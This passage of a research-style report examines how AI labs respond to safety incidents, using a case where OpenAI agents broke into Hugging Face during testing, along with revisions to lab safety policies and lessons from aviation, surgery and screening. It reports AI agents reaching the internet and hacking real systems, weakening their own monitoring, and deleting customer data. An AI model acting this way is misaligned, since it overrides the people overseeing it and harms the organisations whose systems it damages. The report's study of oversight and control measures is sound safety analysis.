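OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and halted all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July. It later announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

The company gave two reasons for the pause, the incident and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the incident, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that level, and that OpenAI had never paused any development over safety concerns until then. A written limit therefore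 had an effect when a model approached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and set out stronger safeguards for release.

Under the most important new rule, staff are expected to pause an activity when monitoring raises an alert of the most severe kind, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which NASA failed to do on the night before Challenger's launch.

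OpenAI also required monitoring whenever it gives tools to models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. It promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. By November it was training models without internet access and automatically stopping work if a monitor detected that a model had reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

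These measures depend heavily on monitoring that agents may weaken. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken that monitoring, and the company had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

### Testing the policies for learning or drift

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a company is learning or normalizing deviance. If it is learning, its safety policy should change when it gets new safety information, and its thresholds should become stricter or more precise. If it is normalizing deviance, changes should follow competitors' moves, and the policy's language should become more permissive. They leave the test to future work, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough versions of their policies to try a rough version of it.

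Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, between September 2023 and July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without such safeguards. Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in version 3.0, issued in February 2026.

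Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic now promises to delay if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards and its own fall short. In a close race with careless rivals, it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one.

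By Anthropic's account, the biggest change to its policy was a response to what competitors might do. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal defense of the change, points out that earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The original promise was therefore weaker than many readers thought, but the new version still makes less of it binding.

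OpenAI's framework has had a similar provision since April 2025, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. The April 2025 revision also put more emphasis on the danger of models misbehaving inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, calls this a clear improvement but describes the safeguards as so vaguely specified that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

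| Revision | Change | Direction | Main reason | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Regular tests every six months instead of three | Looser | Frequent tests left less time for thorough ones | Learning, judging by the reason |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A new threshold for models that speed up AI research | Stricter | Progress could outrun the ability to evaluate it | Learning |
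| OpenAI, April 2025 | Requirements may change if a rival's safeguards are weaker | Looser | Competitors' conduct | Normalization |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The security standard covers fewer kinds of insider | Looser | Theft by insiders was not the main danger | Unclear |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to hold back unsafe models | Looser | Competitors' conduct | Normalization |
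| Anthropic, April 2026 | The trust that helps oversee the company can request outside reviews | Stricter | None stated in the change log | Unclear |

In the first row, the two parts of the test conflict. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush. The change was based on experience with testing, which suggests learning, but it made the rule more permissive, as Alaska Airlines' changes to its greasing intervals did. To judge the change, an outsider would need to know whether the longer interval produced better tests and how much the models changed between them.

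The timing of a policy change is also weak evidence of its cause, because AI companies release models so often. Suppose competitors release an important model once a month on average, at random times. The chance that at least one release falls in the 30 days before any given policy change is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. About five of Anthropic's eight revisions would then follow a competitor's release within 30 days by chance alone. A fair test would require someone to list competitive events and safety findings before looking at the revision dates.

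Even a clear link to competition would not establish normalization in Vaughan's sense. Anthropic argued openly that keeping its old promise unilaterally could make matters worse, not that the promise was unnecessary because nothing had gone wrong. That is closer to a deliberate response to production pressure. The argument may be right, but it depends on how rivals would behave if one company stopped.

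This small comparison suggests that the same company can learn from its mistakes while loosening its promises because of competitors. After the July incident, OpenAI made its monitoring stricter and said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but it still cited the April 2025 version when it rated Astra in September. Anthropic plans a separate policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The provisions about competitors will be the ones to compare when the new documents appear.

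### The laboratories' reply

AI companies can answer that organizations drifting toward disaster do not usually publish their failures, employ people to look for dangers, or stop profitable work. OpenAI released its technical report five weeks after its first statement. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety research groups, to investigate the agents' behavior and publish their findings. METR said this set an excellent precedent.

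Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practices at one company put pressure on the others, partly because job candidates tell the companies they turn down why they chose Anthropic. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that at the end of November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

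These costs count against the simplest version of the drift argument. But NASA also halted flights when a threat was clear, and OpenAI let its test continue after a more ambiguous warning on 27 June. A company that pauses releases can also still lose control of a dangerous model during a test. The model most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

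Publishing failures is also limited as evidence. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew of its part in it, so the case does not show what OpenAI would have disclosed if nobody outside had noticed. The security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. These disclosures fit Amodei's view that openness can spread, but they also mean similar containment failures occurred at three companies.

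The number of safety staff is also a poor guide unless they can change decisions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures from OpenAI, including that of its head of safety systems. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI disputes. People leave companies for many reasons, and a reorganization can strengthen or weaken safety work. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner saw the August pause as a positive sign and argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards.

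### What outsiders cannot see

The independent investigation left out most of OpenAI's warning period. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. The two organizations received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which are good evidence about the agents but not about the managers. Nearly everything public about the May sighting, the 27 June decision and the restart comes from OpenAI.

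Nobody outside OpenAI has records like those Vaughan had for Challenger that would show who approved the restart, what they knew and whether anyone objected. OpenAI was still reviewing its handling of such incidents when it published the technical report. Outsiders also don't know how many tests ran without monitoring and caused no harm.

Published safety policies have a similar gap: they show what a company promised but not every exception it made. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's safeguards in detail, but the public version omits sensitive passages. In July, Anthropic restricted access to the complete reports from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200 employees, citing sensitive information and the company's growth. Outside reviewers can still see nearly everything, though different reviewers may read different sections. The restriction may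 be sensible security, but fewer employees can now notice a mistake in the full assessment.

By late August, Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident, and other states had asked OpenAI to preserve its internal documents. Those records could show whether anyone argued against resuming the tests on 7 July, and what answer they received.

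## Measures that keep safeguards working

Subpoenas and investigations explain why a safeguard weakened only after harm has occurred. Some industries look for weakened safeguards earlier by testing the people who perform a check, having them practice, or collecting reports of near misses. Experiments or field data support several of these measures, but most measures proposed for AI agents are still supported only by reasoning.

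### Planted test cases

Airport screeners almost never see a bomb, and people miss rare things more often than common ones, even when looking for them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. In the United States, airport security directors must check the results monthly and assign more training to screeners who score below a secret target, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the Government Accountability Office.

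Screeners' scores on planted images do reflect how well they find real threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted images, so a score of 90% does not mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

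A fair score also requires many test images. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people and the rest from chance. For decisions that affect someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images. The number grew over the years because average scores rose to about 90%, leaving little difference between screeners to measure. Screeners may have become more skillful or learned to recognize the images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners rated 34% of planted images as artificial or unrealistic.

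Laboratory experiments suggest that planting can also improve detection, but only of the kind of target that is planted. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment, the target could be a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, students got better at finding only that letter. A company that plants only deletion commands might similarly train its reviewers to notice deletions but still miss leaked passwords.

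Planted displays made up a sixth to a quarter of everything the students saw. The share is far lower at airports, so the benefit may be smaller there. The European airport's data can't be used to check this because it has no comparison group of screeners who never saw planted images.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether planted cases could replace a second reader. Volunteers looked for simulated tumors either in pairs, with a third person to settle disagreements, or alone with planted images added. In the more realistic of two experiments, people working alone found more targets but raised more false alarms, and were about as good as the pairs at telling targets from harmless shapes. Those working alone saw about five planted images for every seven real ones, so removing the second reader saved no work. With only seven pairs, the experiment could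 have missed a modest difference, but Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

Managers who give feedback on ordinary cases may unintentionally make people more likely to miss rare ones. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people who learned the result of every search missed more rare targets, probably because the results kept confirming that nothing was there.

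Tests of safeguards need maintenance too. HSToday reported that US airports had incomplete results in every year from 2009 to 2014 for tests that insert fake threat images into baggage X-rays, partly because some machines could not upload the results automatically. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has since acted on the Government Accountability Office's recommendation to collect all the results.

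### Practice at doing the work by hand

Another remedy is to give the work back to people for short periods. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used a flight task like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. An automatic routine monitored the engines over three half-hour sessions. After 40 minutes, everyone in one group monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes before the automation took over again. In another group, only people who had missed too many of the automation's failures did this, and a control group never did.

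All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then had a manual period caught significantly more after it. This result suggests that an organization could save effort by giving extra practice only to people whose monitoring has slipped. However, the experiment followed the groups for only about 40 minutes afterwards, so it can't show how often people would need to repeat the practice.

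Keeping people involved all the time may also help. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found that in a simulated air traffic control task, people whose automation did less of the work were faster to resolve the conflicts it missed.

A software team could have each engineer write and apply a few database changes by hand every month, on a copy of the database. Neither experiment involved programmers, so the value of this practice for them is an inference.

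### Surgical checklists

Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied eight hospitals in eight countries that adopted a 19-item checklist. Surgical teams paused before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the room to confirm details aloud, such as the patient's identity and the surgical site. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

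Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the outcomes of more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance, and complications hardly changed. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with one as large as Haynes found.

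Hospitals in Ontario reported using the checklist in nearly all operations. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an editorial that it probably failed because teams were not really using it. A team ordered to report compliance can tick every box without anyone stopping to listen. Leape's explanation is plausible, but Urbach's group did not watch operations, so their study can't confirm it. Haynes's hospitals also started with about twice Ontario's death rate, which left more room for improvement, and Haynes's study had no comparison group.

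A randomized trial gives better evidence that the checklist can work. Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned the order in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted it, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The checklist seems to help when teams learn to use it properly, but a high compliance rate is poor evidence that they do. Similarly, a software company that counts approvals has poor evidence that its reviewers are checking the work properly, and it would learn more from planted cases.

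### Confidential incident reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning other airlines.

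The FAA then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. It works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read the account and may call the reporter with questions.
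3. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or another organization that can fix it. NASA cannot order a repair.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no record of the name.
5. NASA removes other identifying details and can then add the account to a public database.

The strip is useful if the FAA later finds that the reporter broke a rule. The FAA normally waives the penalty if the reporter filed within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, was not involved in a crime or an accident, and had a clean enforcement record for the previous five years.

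The system has collected more than two million reports, and individual alerts have led to repairs and clearer procedures. It is harder to establish whether the system prevents accidents, because it has covered the whole country since it began, leaving no similar airlines without it for comparison. The number of reports doesn't settle the question either, since it may rise because flying has become more dangerous or because more people trust NASA. The case for the system therefore rests on reasoning and good individual examples.

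A Railway customer lost production data eleven days before PocketOS did, which put it in much the same position as the United crew. A shared reporting system for AI agents might have spread the warning, but it would need different information from an aviation system, because a pilot can describe what happened in the cockpit, while a developer may not know which commands an agent ran. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. They point out that public incident databases usually lack the agent's written reasoning, because companies consider it sensitive. Nobody has tested this proposal, and the logs could expose customers' private data.

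### Safeguards for agents

The most common proposal for agents is to match permissions to the risk of each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* gives similar advice, partly to prevent approval fatigue. It also recommends giving an agent its own narrow credentials instead of the developer's. According to employees, Kiro lacked such credentials in December.

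The case for this rests mainly on reasoning. AWS, which sells Kiro and uses it as the running example, reports no trial of its framework. In the experiment where people wrote their own rules, they mostly chose "ask" and then approved the requests. A company that adopts such a scheme should therefore put its most dangerous actions in the forbidden group, so that safety doesn't depend on someone noticing a problem at the right moment.

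The case for making changes reversible is similar. A 48-hour delay on deletions would have helped PocketOS whatever the agent's reason for deleting the data. But a leaked password can't be made secret again, and backups don't help if the agent can delete them too. Developers may also take more risks once they know they can reverse a mistake. No experiment has measured how much this would reduce the benefit.

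Survey evidence supports setting permissions for the whole team. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, compared with 2.1% for differences between kinds of work, such as documentation and security. Shared settings would reduce the variation between developers. However, nobody has tested whether they reduce harm, and one bad setting would affect the whole team.

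A company could also require a comparison between the automation and the human check it would replace before anyone drops the check. The Swedish mammography trial shows that such a comparison is possible, and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is a cheaper version for agents. Both tested particular replacements. The idea that requiring these comparisons would reduce a company's accidents is an inference, since nobody has compared companies with and without the requirement.

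### Three state laws

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe three US state laws for developers of the most advanced AI models.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
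| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's is the first state law to require independent audits. Depending on how much access the company must give, an auditor might find exceptions to its safety policy that the public never sees.

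None of the three requires a company to keep code review or a second approver if it merely uses agents. California's reporting rule targets catastrophic risks, so an ordinary database loss would not normally have to be reported. Companies still make most decisions about dropping a check themselves.

### A worked decision: ending second approval for database changes

Suppose a team's agents propose 1,000 database changes a month and a second engineer has to approve each one. The team wants to replace that engineer with a checking program and an automatic backup of the affected data before every change. The numbers below are invented, but a real team could use the same method.

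The team first limits the proposal to changes it can undo, so deleting a database or its backups still needs two people. It then reads the past year's rejected changes to find out which mistakes the second engineer caught.

By the 3/*n* calculation, seven months without a serious failure would still be compatible with five a year, so the team plants 200 harmful changes among the real ones. Someone who did not build the program writes them, using the past rejections, incidents at other companies and a few unfamiliar kinds of mistake. The team plants 30 a month, about the rate at which airports plant threats, so planting all 200 takes roughly seven months.

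The engineers know that tests will occur but not when. A change planted as a test never reaches the live database, even if someone approves it. The engineer and the review program each assess every change without access to the other's answer. During testing, a real change goes ahead only if both approve it, so customers keep their existing protection.

Before starting, the team writes down what would count as success. The program's catch rate may be at most 5 percentage points below the engineers', even at the unfavorable end of the 95% confidence interval. It may also block no more than 20 harmless changes a month, because engineers tend to switch off a tool that keeps interrupting them. Suppose these are the results for the planted changes:

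| | Program blocked | Program allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer rejected | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Engineer approved | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The program caught 80% of the 200 planted cases, and the engineers caught 50%. Only the program caught 70 of the cases and only the engineers caught 10, so the difference is (70 − 10)/200, or 30 percentage points. Its standard error is √(80 − 60²/200)/200, or about 3.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 22 to 38 points in the program's favor, so the program passes easily. The planted cases may have made the engineers more alert than usual, in which case the program's real advantage is larger.

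The number of tests matters more when the result is close. If the program had caught 55% and the engineers 50%, with 90 disagreements, the interval would run from about −4 to 14 points and the program would narrowly pass. With half as many tests and the same percentages, the interval would run from −8 to 18, and the team would have to keep the second engineer or continue testing.

The fair comparison is with the protection in place now. If the program is new, replacing the engineers with it loses the ten catches that only an engineer made but gains 70 others. If the program was already running alongside the engineers, removing the engineers loses the ten and gains no safety. The ten changes may also have something in common, such as breaking an unwritten business rule, and the team could keep sending changes of that kind to a person.

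The team can then test the backup plan with the 40 harmful changes that the program allowed. They run the changes on a copy of the database, see whether anyone notices the damage and try to restore the data. Even if all 40 restores succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 7%, so any failure at this stage should stop the proposal.

If the program passes all these tests, the team ends second approval for a randomly chosen half of its databases and keeps it for the other half for six months. This comparison is too small to detect a modest increase in risk, but it could reveal a large one. The team counts harm per month as well as per change, because faster approval will probably lead to more changes. A manager outside the team signs the decision, and second approval returns automatically after any loss the team cannot reverse.

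The team repeats the planted tests, with some new cases, whenever it changes the agent's model, the checking program or the agent's access. The program can check the cases in an afternoon, since it does not get tired and the cases do not have to be mixed with real work. A smaller team with 100 changes a month would need more than five years to plant 200 cases at the same rate, so it would do better to share the test with other teams or keep the second engineer.
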